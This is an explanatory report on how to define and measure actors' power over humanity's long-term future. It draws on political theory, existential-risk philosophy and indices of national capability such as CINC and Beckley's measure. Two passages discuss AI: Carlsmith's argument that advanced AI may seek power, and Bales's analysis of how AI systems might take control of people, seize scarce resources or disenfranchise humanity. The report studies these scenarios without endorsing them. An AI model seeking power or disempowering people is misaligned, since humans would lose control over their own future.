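# Defining and measuring the power of actors to shape humanity's long-term future

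## What it means to have power over humanity's future

Power over humanity's long-term future is an actor's ability to affect whether humanity survives and, if it does, what kind of future it has. The subject belongs partly to political theory, where scholars have long disagreed about what power is, and partly to macrostrategy, the study of how present choices affect the very long run. Few people hold much of this power. FJehn (2026) observes in *Who shapes global risk?* that his neighbours have no influence on whether Pakistan and India fight a nuclear war, and that very few groups usually have the means to influence such events.

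Wealth is an uncertain guide to who has power over humanity's long-term future. A very rich soft-drink firm might employ hundreds of thousands of people and have ready access to ministers, yet make no decision that changes anything about the world 200 years later. A naval officer unknown outside his service might prevent a nuclear war by refusing his consent to the firing of a nuclear weapon. The firm is far more powerful by most ordinary standards, but only the officer would have affected the long-term future.

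The officer has a real counterpart. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59 surfaced at night to charge its batteries, surrounded by American ships and aircraft. It carried one nuclear torpedo. In the usual account, the captain could launch it only if all three senior officers on board consented, so a single refusal was enough to stop him. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* repeats this account but warns that the details are controversial.

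The National Security Archive (2022), which has spent two decades collecting records of the episode, gives a more complicated account. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said in a 2012 interview that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had already started and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo to be prepared. Savitsky could not get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still up on the conning tower. He saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Much of this is second-hand. Neither Ketov nor the other submariners who confirmed the order witnessed the exchange on the tower, and Arkhipov left out his own part in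 his only known public statement about that night. The evidence supports the claim that Arkhipov calmed his captain in time, but it does not establish that he exercised a formal veto.

A single torpedo would have settled humanity's fate only if the Americans had answered it, the exchange had grown into a general war, and the war had done damage from which humanity never recovered. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, quotes President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war in the crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". That estimate doesn't include the chance that humanity would never have recovered from such a war.

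### Existential catastrophe and existential risk

Philosophers call an event that includes that last step an existential catastrophe. Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Under Nick Bostrom's earlier definition, it happens if Earth-originating intelligent life either dies out too soon or survives but permanently loses most of its chance of developing in a desirable way. Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life", so our descendants count even if biologists would class them as another species. An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, so people can raise existential risk without any catastrophe following, as the crews around B-59 perhaps did.

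If humanity's "potential" means the value of the best future still possible, which is one natural reading, then some events that seem to be existential catastrophes don't count as such. Greaves gives the example of a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but which people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. Because they might succeed, the best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover. On this reading, humanity has lost no potential, so the takeover is not an existential catastrophe.

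Her remedy is to look at expected value, the average of the possible futures' values weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that a free future is worth 100 and that a future under the dictatorship is worth 0, the same as extinction, and suppose for simplicity that people were sure of a free future before the takeover. The best case stays at 100 when the dictators win, while the expected value drops from 100 to 1. In outline, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

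$$E[V]-E[V_C] > \alpha\,\bigl(E[V]-E[V_X]\bigr)$$

where V is the value of the future, the subscript C marks the expectation on the supposition that C happens, X is immediate and painless extinction, and α is some large fraction. Greaves thinks 90% a reasonable choice for α, and 50% too. The dictatorship passes either test.

"On the supposition that C happens" can be read in two ways, and the difference matters when tracing a catastrophe to an actor. Suppose that the dictatorship is in fact permanent, that only its inner circle knows, and that a journalist then finds out and publishes. Everyone's expectations for the future fall sharply that day, but the journalist has only revealed how bad the future already was, without making it worse. Greaves therefore prefers to ask what C would bring about, rather than what people would come to expect on learning of C. For the same reason, bringing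 news of a disaster does not show that someone has the power to cause one.

Ord's wording still works if "potential" means realistic prospects rather than mere possibility, and it covers much more than survival. Greaves describes a nuclear war or pandemic after which a much smaller population lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can permanently support far fewer people. Humanity doesn't die out early in either case. Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggest the term "existential eucatastrophe" for the opposite, an event that improves humanity's prospects as much as an existential catastrophe would damage them. Greaves mentions the successful settlement of space as a possible example. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also discusses how to steer humanity's trajectory, for instance through better collective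 decisions about space. An actor with no influence on extinction could still have a great deal of power over what kind of future survivors have.

### Actors

An actor is a person, a group of any size, or an institution such as a government, company or nonprofit, treated as able to choose and act. The definition includes groups because they have carried out most of history's large-scale actions. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk? (2021)* says that the most powerful human actors are and have been groups equipped with technology, and names countries, corporations, ideologies and cultures. Ideologies and cultures fit the definition badly because they do not deliberate or choose. An ideology can change what millions of people do, but it is better thought of as an influence on actors than as an actor.

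*Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power* (MichaelA and JustinShovelain, 2020) warns that a group's power may not be the sum of its members' powers, and notes that a company's main goals may not be the main goals of any of its directors or employees. People acting together can do things that none of them could do any part of alone, which is why the political theorist Hannah Arendt tied power to acting "in concert" and thought that it vanished when the group dispersed. A group's rules also affect what its members can do. If a launch needs three officers' consent, any one of them can prevent it, but only all three together can bring it about. By contrast, FJehn notes that the US president alone has the authority to order a nuclear strike, without any adviser's consent. Requiring others' consent would move power from one person to several without changing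 the number of warheads.

A group's voting procedure can even make it do what most of its members oppose. Suppose five officers will fire if three things are true: their ship is under attack, war has begun, and they have lost contact with headquarters. One officer doubts the first, another the second, and another the third, while the remaining two accept all of them. If the five vote on each point separately, each passes by four votes to one, and they fire. If they vote directly on whether to fire, only two are in favour, and they hold their fire. The officers' opinions are the same in both cases, so a list of the members with their views and resources would not be enough to predict what the group can or will do.

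### Ability, use and accident

This report uses "power" in two senses. Power-to is an actor's ability to bring about outcomes it wants, and power-over is its ability to determine what other actors do, want or believe. An engineer who can deflect an asteroid has power-to. A president who can order a launch also has power-over, because other people have to carry out the order. *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh 2023) describes two rival conceptions of power built on these ideas, and theorists still dispute which of them is basic.

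In practice the two overlap a good deal, because most ways of affecting the long-term future depend on what other people do. The political scientist Robert Dahl's formula for power-over, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), is that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. If Ketov's account is right, Arkhipov had this kind of power over Savitsky, and he seems to have needed neither a threat nor an order. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below*, which follows the philosopher Amy Allen, allows that people with power-over may constrain others' choices without intending to.

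An actor can have power without using it. Vetter points out in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that, in general, a person who refrains from an action must have been able to perform it. Steven Lukes calls power a potentiality "that may never be actualized". A government that keeps nuclear weapons for decades without firing one has the power to fire them the whole time. This makes it hard to infer power from the historical record, because the record consists mostly of what actors did, and some of the greatest powers over humanity's future have never been used.

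Peter Morriss distinguishes a looser and a stricter sense of ability, which he calls "ability" and "ableness". Ability covers all the outcomes a person could bring about if certain conditions held, while ableness covers only those the person can bring about as things actually stand. Dowding applies this distinction to measuring people's capabilities. Savitsky had a working nuclear torpedo and a crew trained to launch it, but for a few moments a blocked stairway made his ableness much smaller than his ability.

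The signalling officer who blocked the stairway raises a different problem. If the delay gave Arkhipov time to step in, the officer may have affected the outcome as much as Arkhipov did. Yet it would be odd to call the officer powerful, because as far as anyone has reported, he had no idea that being in the way mattered. Greaves has a more extreme case, in which helping a stranger across the road changes which people are later born and so leads, a century later, to a permanent totalitarian takeover. The helper had an enormous effect on the future but no power over it in any useful sense, because nobody could have foreseen the result and, for all anyone could tell at the time, refusing to help was just as likely to end in disaster.

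Many important effects on the future are neither intended nor accidental. FJehn thinks that the institutions that most endanger the world probably do not want to ruin it, but accept the danger because they seek profit and face competitors. He adds that the fossil fuel industry knew about global warming for decades. Such damage is within an actor's power because the actor can foresee it and could choose differently, so a definition of power should not consider only what actors want.

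### Why anyone wants to measure it

People who hope to improve the long-term future have limited time and money, and much of what they can do is change how others act. MichaelA and JustinShovelain, writing for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, propose judging such efforts by their effects on three traits of an actor: its benevolence (roughly, how well its values fit the goal of a good long-term future), its intelligence and its power. Better values matter more when an actor can act on them effectively. More power helps an actor with good plans but makes one with bad or mistaken plans more dangerous.

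A measure of power can help people decide whom to inform. In a study described by FJehn, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people from government, civil society and business about global catastrophic risk. One interviewee valued conversations with people who might later advise a sovereign wealth fund, because a slight change in how such a person sees the world could redirect tens of billions of dollars. Funders have a similar reason to care, and Forethought lists "empowering responsible actors" among its proposals. Others want to know whom to constrain. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, also in FJehn's survey, argue for keeping people with traits such as psychopathy and sadism out of powerful positions.

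Motive alone is a bad guide to which actors to watch. FJehn reports that Kallenborn and Ackerman searched the literature for groups with both the will and the capability to destroy humanity directly and found none. They did find groups that could have disrupted an effort to protect humanity if one had been under way. For example, terrorists could probably sabotage a mission to deflect an asteroid. Such a group has almost no power over humanity's future in most years, but it might have a great deal in a year when humanity depends on such a mission.

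A measure of power can show where actors' values and judgment matter most. It cannot settle any of these decisions by itself, because the actor most worth funding and the actor most worth restraining may have equal power and differ only in their values and judgment. Researchers can assess an actor's power by measuring five things. The first is the resources it holds, such as money, weapons, people or computing hardware. The second is how far it determines what other actors do. The third is the range of goals it could attain, and how reliably it could attain them. The fourth is how much the probability of an existential catastrophe depends on what it chooses. The fifth is how long the effects of its choices last before others undo them or they fade, if they ever do.

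## How power is defined when the stakes are existential

Measuring power requires first deciding what counts as having it, and the definitions in use disagree even about simple cases. Three cases show most of the disagreement. Vasily Arkhipov calmed his captain aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis. A rich soft-drink firm constantly gets its way but changes nothing about the world 200 years later. An imaginary space agency has built a rocket that could deflect an asteroid but has never had to launch it.

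### Will, resistance and intended effects

The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. Defining power as a probability makes it a matter of degree. A minister who overcomes official opposition nine times in ten has more power than one who overcomes it half the time.

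Arkhipov had power in Weber's sense because he wanted Savitsky to wait and prevailed, even though Savitsky wanted to dive and prepare the torpedo. The soft-drink firm also has power in this sense, because it can impose prices on reluctant bottlers. The definition applies equally to disputes over bottling and nuclear war. The space agency is harder to fit under it, because the agency has no social relationship with an asteroid and the asteroid has no will to oppose it. If legislators tried to cancel the launch and failed, the agency would have shown power over them, but deflecting the asteroid would still not count as power.

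Weber found this concept too broad for sociology, since almost any personal quality or combination of circumstances might let someone impose his will. He preferred the narrower concept of "imperative control", which is the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. In his example, a big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has imperative control over them only if its managers can give them orders and expect them to obey because they are orders. A president who orders a nuclear strike relies on imperative control, while Arkhipov, if he simply persuaded his captain, had power without it. Weber also thought that material self-interest alone is an unstable reason for a ruler's staff to obey, and that rulers therefore try to make people believe in their legitimacy. A president's power to launch a nuclear strike depends partly on such beliefs.

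The philosopher Bertrand Russell defined power as "the production of intended effects" (*Power*, 1938). This definition requires no opponent, so deflecting an asteroid counts. *Social theory and the problem of power* (Social Theory Applied, 2013) explains that power over others is always relational, whereas a person may have the power to accomplish something alone. Russell's "production" has to mean the ability to produce, since an agency that has never launched its rocket has not produced any effect with it. His wording also leaves out damage that an actor foresees but does not intend, such as the warming caused by an oil company that only wants to sell fuel.

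Russell thought of power as a quantity. Write $E_A$ for the set of intended effects that A achieves. If A and B have similar desires, then A has more power than B when

$$E_B \subset E_A$$

that is, when A achieves everything B achieves and something else besides. Often neither set contains the other. Russell imagines two artists who both want to paint well and to become rich. One paints good pictures, the other gets rich, and there is no exact way to tell which has more power. He still allowed a rough comparison between someone who achieves many intended effects and someone who achieves few. That comparison would put the soft-drink firm far above Arkhipov, since the firm gets hundreds of things it wants every week and Arkhipov, that night, got one. Anyone who wants the opposite ranking has to weight effects by their importance, and the weights have to come from a view about what matters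 in the long-term future, because the concept of power does not supply them.

### When nobody resists

Powerful actors sometimes face no resistance because they have prevented it. The political theorist Steven Lukes (2005), in *Power*, distinguishes three dimensions of power: winning open disputes, keeping disputes away from the people who could decide them, and shaping what others want so that no dispute arises. Suppose a government wants to keep a nuclear arsenal that some of its citizens oppose. It could outvote them in parliament, keep the arsenal off parliament's agenda, or educate a generation that cannot imagine being safe without the arsenal. An observer who counted contested votes would see the government's power only in the first case, even though its control over the country may be greatest in the third.

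In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) applies the same idea to AI systems. They might influence civilisation indirectly by shaping what people believe and prefer, without having to win arguments or give orders.

Arkhipov changed Savitsky's mind about whether war had begun, and did so in Savitsky's own interest. His case fits poorly with the 1974 edition of Lukes's book, in which A exercises power over B by affecting B in a manner contrary to B's interests. Lukes conceded in the second edition that this definition covered only domination, one kind of power, and that he had focused too much on the exercise of power. The harder problem is showing that contented citizens are under someone's power, because a critic needs a standard for their interests beyond what they say they want, and critics disagree about the standard.

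The problem is worse for future generations, because people who do not yet exist cannot resist, so no one alive today literally imposes a decision on them "despite resistance". Present actors may still decide whether those people will exist and under what institutions they will live. A definition suited to the long-term future therefore has to include power over people who will never have a chance to oppose it.

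### Holdings, exercise and ability

Peter Morriss warned against two common mistakes about power, the vehicle fallacy and the exercise fallacy. Whisky, for example, has the power to make people drunk because it contains alcohol, which philosophers call the vehicle of the power. It exercises the power when somebody drinks it and gets drunk. The vehicle fallacy is equating the power with the alcohol, and the exercise fallacy is equating it with the drunkenness, even though whisky has the power before anyone opens the bottle.

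The space agency's power to deflect an asteroid is easy to mistake for the launch of a rocket or for the rocket itself. The agency has this power before any launch, and the rocket is only a means of using it. If the agency had no fuel for the rocket, or learned of the asteroid a week before impact, it would still own the rocket but could not protect anyone.

Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that equating power with resources is not a fallacy if one measures the resources relationally. For example, the power of money depends on how much other people have. Ten million pounds will win an auction if the richest rival has nine million, but not if the rival has eleven. The power of a vote also depends on other people. Dowding mentions studies of US state supreme courts which found that decisions go with the first voters more often when judges vote in order of seniority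 than when the order is reversed or random. Each judge always has one vote, but early votes seem to influence later ones. He concludes that strategy, meaning how actors respond to one another, is part of the concept of power.

Dowding's reply succeeds, but it makes a simple inventory of resources much less useful. Arkhipov would have held the same rank on any submarine in the brigade, but the outcome depended on his standing with this captain, on the conning tower, while the stairway was blocked. Describing his "resources" relationally therefore requires describing most of the situation.

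### Separating power from values and intelligence

The definitions so far all come from social theory. MichaelA and JustinShovelain judge actors by their benevolence, intelligence and power, and they define power more narrowly. They count as power any non-intellectual ability or resource that would help an actor carry out its plans, such as wealth, political influence, persuasiveness or physical force. Intelligence covers intellectual abilities and factual beliefs that help an actor make and carry out plans suited to its values.

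On B-59, Arkhipov used intelligence to see that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and power to get Savitsky to listen. An officer with equal standing who misread the signals might have encouraged the captain to fire. The space agency's knowledge of the asteroid's orbit is part of its intelligence, and its rocket is part of its power.

MichaelA and JustinShovelain accept that one could merge intelligence and power into a single trait, "capability", because both help an actor carry out plans. But they keep the two separate because intelligence is more likely to change which plan the actor chooses. Their example is someone who sincerely wants to benefit future generations and campaigns against nuclear power generation, which they assume for illustration is a mistake. Learning more about the world's largest risks may lead this person to switch to a better cause, while a large donation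 would just expand the same campaign.

A toy model shows why more power can do harm. Let q be how good an actor's plan is for the long-term future, with a negative value for a harmful plan, and let p be how effectively the actor can carry it out. If the result is worth

$$V = p \times q$$

then doubling p turns a benefit of 10 into 20, and a loss of 10 into a loss of 20. Good intentions do not help if q is negative anyway. MichaelA and JustinShovelain conclude that increasing an actor's power is safe only above some threshold of benevolence and intelligence combined. More intelligence is a safer gift, though it too can do harm, because a malevolent actor will use it to plan better. More benevolence is the safest of all. They do not say exactly where the thresholds lie, and they expect them to vary with what the actor receives. A purely self-interested military, for example, might do no harm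 with a better understanding of global priorities research but a great deal with a better understanding of biotechnology.

The traits overlap more than the model implies. MichaelA and JustinShovelain note that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy can use its money to hire research analysts and so improve its plans, so power can increase intelligence. Benevolence and intelligence can also bring prestige, which is a form of power. The model classes persuasiveness as power but the ability to coordinate with others as intelligence, and it is hard to say which Arkhipov used with his captain. The split suits individuals better than governments and large companies, which can hire whatever expertise they lack but may still ignore it.

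MichaelA and JustinShovelain's definition also leaves out part of what political theorists would call power. A lone biologist who knows how to make a pandemic pathogen using only cheap equipment would have little power by their definition but a great deal by Russell's. Power-to corresponds to what they call capability.

### Flexible and directed power

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* defines power roughly as whatever would be useful, in a given environment, to many different agents with many different objectives. Money fits this definition because it helps with almost any plan, whereas a rocket built to deflect asteroids helps with very few. Carlsmith wants to predict what advanced AI systems would try to get if nobody knew exactly what their objectives were, so he needs a definition that does not depend on any one actor's plans. He suggests that this sort of power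 can also be thought of as the number of options an agent has.

The phrase "in a given environment" means that what counts as power depends on the setting. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders nonetheless learned to barricade themselves in a room with the blocks. When the seekers began using a ramp to get in, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside with them. Controlling blocks and ramps was therefore a form of power in this environment. The hiders had no direct use for the ramp, but they benefited from keeping it away from the seekers.

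By Carlsmith's definition, the soft-drink firm is the most powerful of the three test cases because its money would help almost any agent pursue almost any goal. Arkhipov is the least powerful because his standing with one submarine captain would be useless to most agents. This ranking is reasonable for predicting what agents will compete for, but poor for identifying the actors on whom a particular catastrophe depends.

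Power can be called flexible if it serves almost any goal its holder might adopt, and directed if it works only for some goals or only under some constraints. The difference is one of degree. Russell compared power to energy because both continually pass from one form into another, and he listed wealth, armaments, civil authority and influence on opinion among the forms of power. He blamed serious practical errors on attempts to isolate one form, especially economic power. The more easily a holder can convert its power into other forms, the more flexible that power is. A billionaire can pay for an advertising campaign or a laboratory, but an astronomer known for careful measurement cannot easily use that reputation to raise an army.

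The researcher Carl Shulman objected to the framework of benevolence, intelligence and power because he worried that people use "power" to mean a fairly flexible ability to pursue varied goals, good or bad, when many resources favour particular goals. For example, norms of reproducible science give prestige to scientists who get real results, but make it hard for them to use that prestige to promote pseudoscience. Democracy gives power to people voters are likely to elect, then pushes them towards what voters approve of. The charity evaluator GiveWell may have substantial influence over donors, but it could not send most of them to a charity that had failed in large, well-designed randomised trials. Shulman concluded that altruists should be especially interested in tools that favour correct views, such as science, debate and betting. Selfish actors, and those whose aims hold up less well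 under scrutiny, have more reason to want flexible power.

MichaelA agreed and said that the same was true of intelligence, because some knowledge is more useful to people who want to benefit the world than to people who want to get rich. He argued that the framework technically already allowed for this, because it defines power by what helps an actor carry out its plans. A tool that mostly helps good plans therefore gives more power to benevolent actors than to malevolent ones. He admitted that the original post had not made this explicit, and he added two footnotes and moved a third into the main text. He also conceded that it may often be better to examine the tool itself than the actors who would receive it.

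His reply is correct about the definition, but it has the odd consequence that GiveWell would lose much of its power if it decided to promote a charity that had failed its trials, even though its staff, money and audience stayed the same. Carlsmith's definition avoids this by considering many agents and many objectives at once, but then GiveWell's influence hardly counts as power. It is clearer to say what resources GiveWell has, how much it could achieve with them for a stated goal, and which other goals it could not serve.

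Directed power also does not always favour good ends. A stolen pathogen is useful for little except killing people or threatening to kill them. Shulman's examples are reassuring because the constraints in them happen to track truth or public approval.

### Whether one actor's gain is another's loss

Whether a company's or government's gain in power is bad for everyone else depends on the kind of power. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt Weber's definition to their concern that AI might let a very few actors disempower most people. They define power as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". Because of the word "including", the definition covers the space agency, which meets no resistance, as well as Arkhipov, who met some. It also covers the soft-drink firm, whose favoured outcomes are small.

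"Secure" should be read strictly here, because actors often get what they favour without having secured it. If ten governments all want peace and peace lasts, that does not show that any one of them could have secured it. Dowding uses "luck" for the part of an actor's success that comes from its preferences happening to match those of others.

Bales examines an argument that uses "power" in two senses: whenever someone gains power, someone else loses it; AI systems will probably seek and gain a great deal of power; so humans will probably lose it. The first premise is true of domination, which Bales defines as illegitimate power over another, but false of power-to. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, while patients can also do more because they are healthy. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that power helps with many objectives,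 as in Carlsmith's definition. That reason concerns power-to, so it does not follow that humans will probably lose power.

Bales avoids calling power "zero-sum", because that would require a common scale on which gains and losses add up to zero. He also points out that having power over people doesn't necessarily disempower them. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players consent and benefit.

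Bales sets out what a more careful argument for human disempowerment would have to establish. AI systems might take power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. The systems would need to be strong enough to control people but still weak enough to benefit from human labour or be threatened by human opposition. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and thinks it may not exist. The argument is also simplest if force works better than trade. But force invites retaliation, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, and trade can make a potential enemy less dangerous.

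The systems might also harm people by gaining power-to, even if they don't aim to control anyone. Some resources are scarce, so when one party acquires more, less is left for others, although a new mining technology can increase the supply for everyone. How much this matters depends largely on the systems' goals. A system that has to give advice on a single share purchase within the next minute needs few resources. One that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or scale, could always use more, and might eventually take what people need to live decent lives, a loss Bales calls "incapacitation".

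Bales uses "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. This loss bears most directly on the long-term future, and it can happen even if people live well. In one of his scenarios, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Humans then have no say in most of what happens. He leaves partly open whether this counts as disempowerment, because he thinks that depends on how bad the situation would be. Writing in 2024, he judged that the most radical outcomes depend on strong and speculative claims about AI, and that the matter was unsettled.

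His distinction leaves out that one actor's power-to can reduce another's when both care about the same outcome. The cancer researcher and the patients can all gain because they are not competing over one decision. But if a government can ensure that a certain weapon exists, whatever anyone else does, then no one else can ensure that it does not exist. The ability to secure an outcome over all resistance is exclusive in this way, even when its holder never gives anyone an order. Many of the outcomes that matter most for humanity's future, such as whether humanity survives, are shared by everyone, so gains in power-to come at others' expense more often here than in ordinary life.

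### What a definition has to specify

Much of the disagreement disappears once a claim about power is complete. "The space agency is powerful" is not complete. A complete claim would identify an outcome O, a date T by which it should hold, the resistance r that the agency would meet, and the alternative $a_0$ with which to compare its best action. One simple way to write the agency's power to promote O is

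$$\max_{a}\Pr(O \text{ at } T \mid a, r)-\Pr(O \text{ at } T \mid a_0, r)$$

where a ranges over the actions that the agency could knowingly take. Suppose that an asteroid will certainly kill everyone unless someone deflects it, that the rocket works 80% of the time, and that nobody else has one. If O is that humanity survives the year and $a_0$ is doing nothing, the agency's power is 0.8. If saboteurs would stop half of its attempts, the figure drops to 0.4, though the agency owns exactly what it owned before.

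How much power an actor has can vary greatly with the outcome considered. The agency may have enormous power over whether humanity survives but none over whether the survivors live under a dictatorship. The date also matters, since the soft-drink firm can do a good deal to change what people drink in two years but, by assumption, nothing to change the world in 200.

A complete claim about an actor's power also has to include the goals that power would serve. If the law requires the agency to launch at any dangerous asteroid and its staff would obey, the agency can protect humanity but can't extort it by threatening not to launch. Its power is directed, meaning that it serves only some goals. An agency with the same rocket that was free to refuse would have more flexible power. A single officer's veto over a launch is also directed, because it can only prevent a launch.

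The alternative is the easiest part to overlook. Suppose a second agency has an equally good rocket and would launch it if the first did nothing, and there is time for only one attempt. The first agency can still deflect the asteroid, so its power-to is unchanged, but humanity's chance of survival is 80% whether or not that agency acts. Arkhipov's case raises the same difficulty, though the facts are less certain. If he had been on another submarine, Savitsky might have calmed down while the stairway was blocked, or another officer might have changed his mind. The more likely that is, the less humanity's survival depended on Arkhipov, even if he was just as able to calm his captain.

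## Measuring control over resources

A resource measure infers an actor's power from what the actor holds. Such measures are convenient because an analyst can count soldiers or steel before any conflict happens, and without knowing what their owner wants. To build one, the analyst chooses which resources to count, works out each actor's share of the world total, gives each resource a weight, and adds the weighted shares together. If actor i holds the amount $x_{ik}$ of resource k, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1, the actor's score is

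$$R_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{x_{ik}}{\sum_j x_{jk}}$$

Using shares partly addresses Dowding's point that resources matter only in relation to what others have. A country whose army stays the same size scores lower when other armies grow. But the formula doesn't specify which resources to include or how to weight them, and the ranking can depend on both.

### The Composite Index of National Capability

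A codebook from Korbel, the University of Denver's school of international studies, names the two most popular measures of state power in quantitative research as economic size and the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. J. David Singer and his colleagues assembled the first data for CINC in the 1960s, for major powers only. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* now covers all states in the international system from 1816 to 2022. CINC has six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military expenditure. A state's score is the plain average of its world shares:

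$$\text{CINC}_i=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{x_{ik}}{\sum_j x_{jk}}$$

Here is the calculation for an imaginary world with only two states.

| Component | Northland's share | Southland's share |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 20% | 80% |
| Urban population | 30% | 70% |
| Iron and steel production | 40% | 60% |
| Energy consumption | 50% | 50% |
| Military personnel | 30% | 70% |
| Military expenditure | 70% | 30% |
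| **CINC score** | **40%** | **60%** |

Southland scores higher, although Northland spends more than twice as much on its military. Population explains much of Southland's lead, since it enters the index twice and also limits how many soldiers a state can have. If an analyst gave military expenditure half of the total weight and divided the rest equally among the other five components, Northland's score would rise to 52% and the ranking would reverse, even though neither state's resources had changed.

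Population has a similar effect on real scores. In 2012, the last year in version 5.0 of the data, China scored about 0.22 and the United States about 0.14. China had almost a fifth of the world's people and made nearly half of its steel.

A mistake in one component can also greatly distort a score. Version 3.0 listed 15.2 million military personnel for Russia in 2000 instead of about one million, and correcting this typing error cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. Since each component counts for a sixth of the score, Russia's apparent share of the world's soldiers must have been too high by roughly 36 percentage points. Correlates of War warns that data quality varies greatly between states and years, and that each indicator has peculiarities that limit comparisons over time.

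CINC's omissions are the bigger problem for the long-term future. It has no component for nuclear weapons, so a state that built its first one would score higher only if it spent more money, hired more soldiers or used more energy in the process. Companies have no score, even if they make most of the world's AI chips. Korbel offers alternatives, including a Global Power Index, which treat power as a state's potential to bring about the outcomes it wants. But these are also indices of material capabilities, and researchers still have to show that the capabilities produce the outcomes.

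CINC also measured power poorly during the Cold War. By the 1980s the Soviet Union scored higher than the United States, only a few years before the Soviet collapse.

### Net resources

The political scientist Michael Beckley attributes such results to counting what a country has without deducting what it must spend on itself. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), he calls for measuring net resources, meaning assets minus liabilities. A large population produces a lot and supplies many soldiers, but the country also has to feed, police and defend it, and can use only what is left over against a rival.

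Drawing up full balance sheets for every country over two centuries would be impractical, so Beckley uses a shortcut. He multiplies a country's gross domestic product (GDP), its total annual output, by its GDP per capita. With N for population, the score is

$$P=\text{GDP}\times\frac{\text{GDP}}{N}=\frac{\text{GDP}^2}{N}$$

If two countries have equal output but one has four times as many people, the less populous one scores four times as high. Beckley also uses GDP per capita as a proxy for military efficiency, according to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of his book on American power.

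Beckley compares Britain with China in the nineteenth century. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that in 1870 China's GDP was nearly twice Britain's, at about $190 billion against $100 billion in 1990 prices. But output per person was only about $530 in China, compared with $3,190 in Britain. Beckley's formula therefore makes Britain about three times as powerful as China, which fits events much better than GDP does, since British and French troops had occupied Beijing ten years earlier. Beckley also compares Japan with China, imperial Germany with Russia, and the United States with the Soviet Union. In each pair, the more populous country did badly against its richer rival.

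The results from four chosen rivalries could be flukes, so Beckley also tested the measure on disputes and wars involving great powers over the past 200 years. The side with more net resources won more often than the side ahead on gross indicators. He also replaced the usual measures with his own in recent statistical studies from leading journals, and his fitted the data better in most of them.

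Pomeroy and Beckley (2019) debated the measure in *Correspondence*, which appeared in the journal that had published the measure. Any test of this kind is limited because states choose which wars to fight. A government that expects to lose often concedes before fighting starts, so the wars that happen are disproportionately those in which both sides thought they had a chance. Success at predicting who wins those wars is therefore weaker evidence about who would win a conflict that one side has so far avoided.

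Multiplying by GDP per capita also gives a different result from subtracting costs. If each person needed $400 a year to survive, which was roughly Maddison's figure for subsistence, then in 1870 China's output exceeded its subsistence needs by about $47 billion and Britain's by about $88 billion. Britain still leads by this measure, but by less than two to one. The evidence that Britain led is therefore much better than the evidence for how large its lead was.

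The formula gives stranger results when countries merge. Suppose a country with a million people and an output of 100 absorbs a neighbour with a million people and an output of 10. Its score falls from 10,000 to 6,050, which implies that it has lost about two-fifths of its power. Yet it still has everything it had before, and it could choose to spend none of it on the new province.

Present-day comparisons depend heavily on which exchange rate is used. By the International Monetary Fund's April 2025 estimates, the United States scores about ten times as high as China at market exchange rates, but only about 2.3 times as high at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in China. The results differ so much because the formula multiplies GDP by GDP per capita, and the adjustment raises both for China.

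Beckley's measure is probably better than CINC for judging contests between great powers, which is what he designed it for. It is much less useful for assessing existential risk. North Korea scores close to zero because it is poor, but it has nuclear weapons.

### Warheads, chips and computing capacity

An alternative to a general index is to count the particular resources that could cause or prevent a catastrophe. FJehn reports that the United States and Russia hold almost 90% of the world's nuclear weapons and that seven other countries hold the rest. The exact share depends on which warheads one counts. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 Russia had 5,459 of the world's 12,241 warheads and the United States had 5,177, for a combined share of 87%. Their share was 83% without retired warheads waiting to be dismantled, and 89% among warheads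 deployed with operational forces.

Destructive power is not proportional to the number of warheads. India and Pakistan together had about 350 warheads, less than 3% of the total. Yet Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between them could kill more than 2 billion people, mostly through famine, while a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion. These estimates depend on disputed assumptions about how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere. But if they are even roughly right, a country with a small share of the warheads can have a large share of the power to cause a catastrophe.

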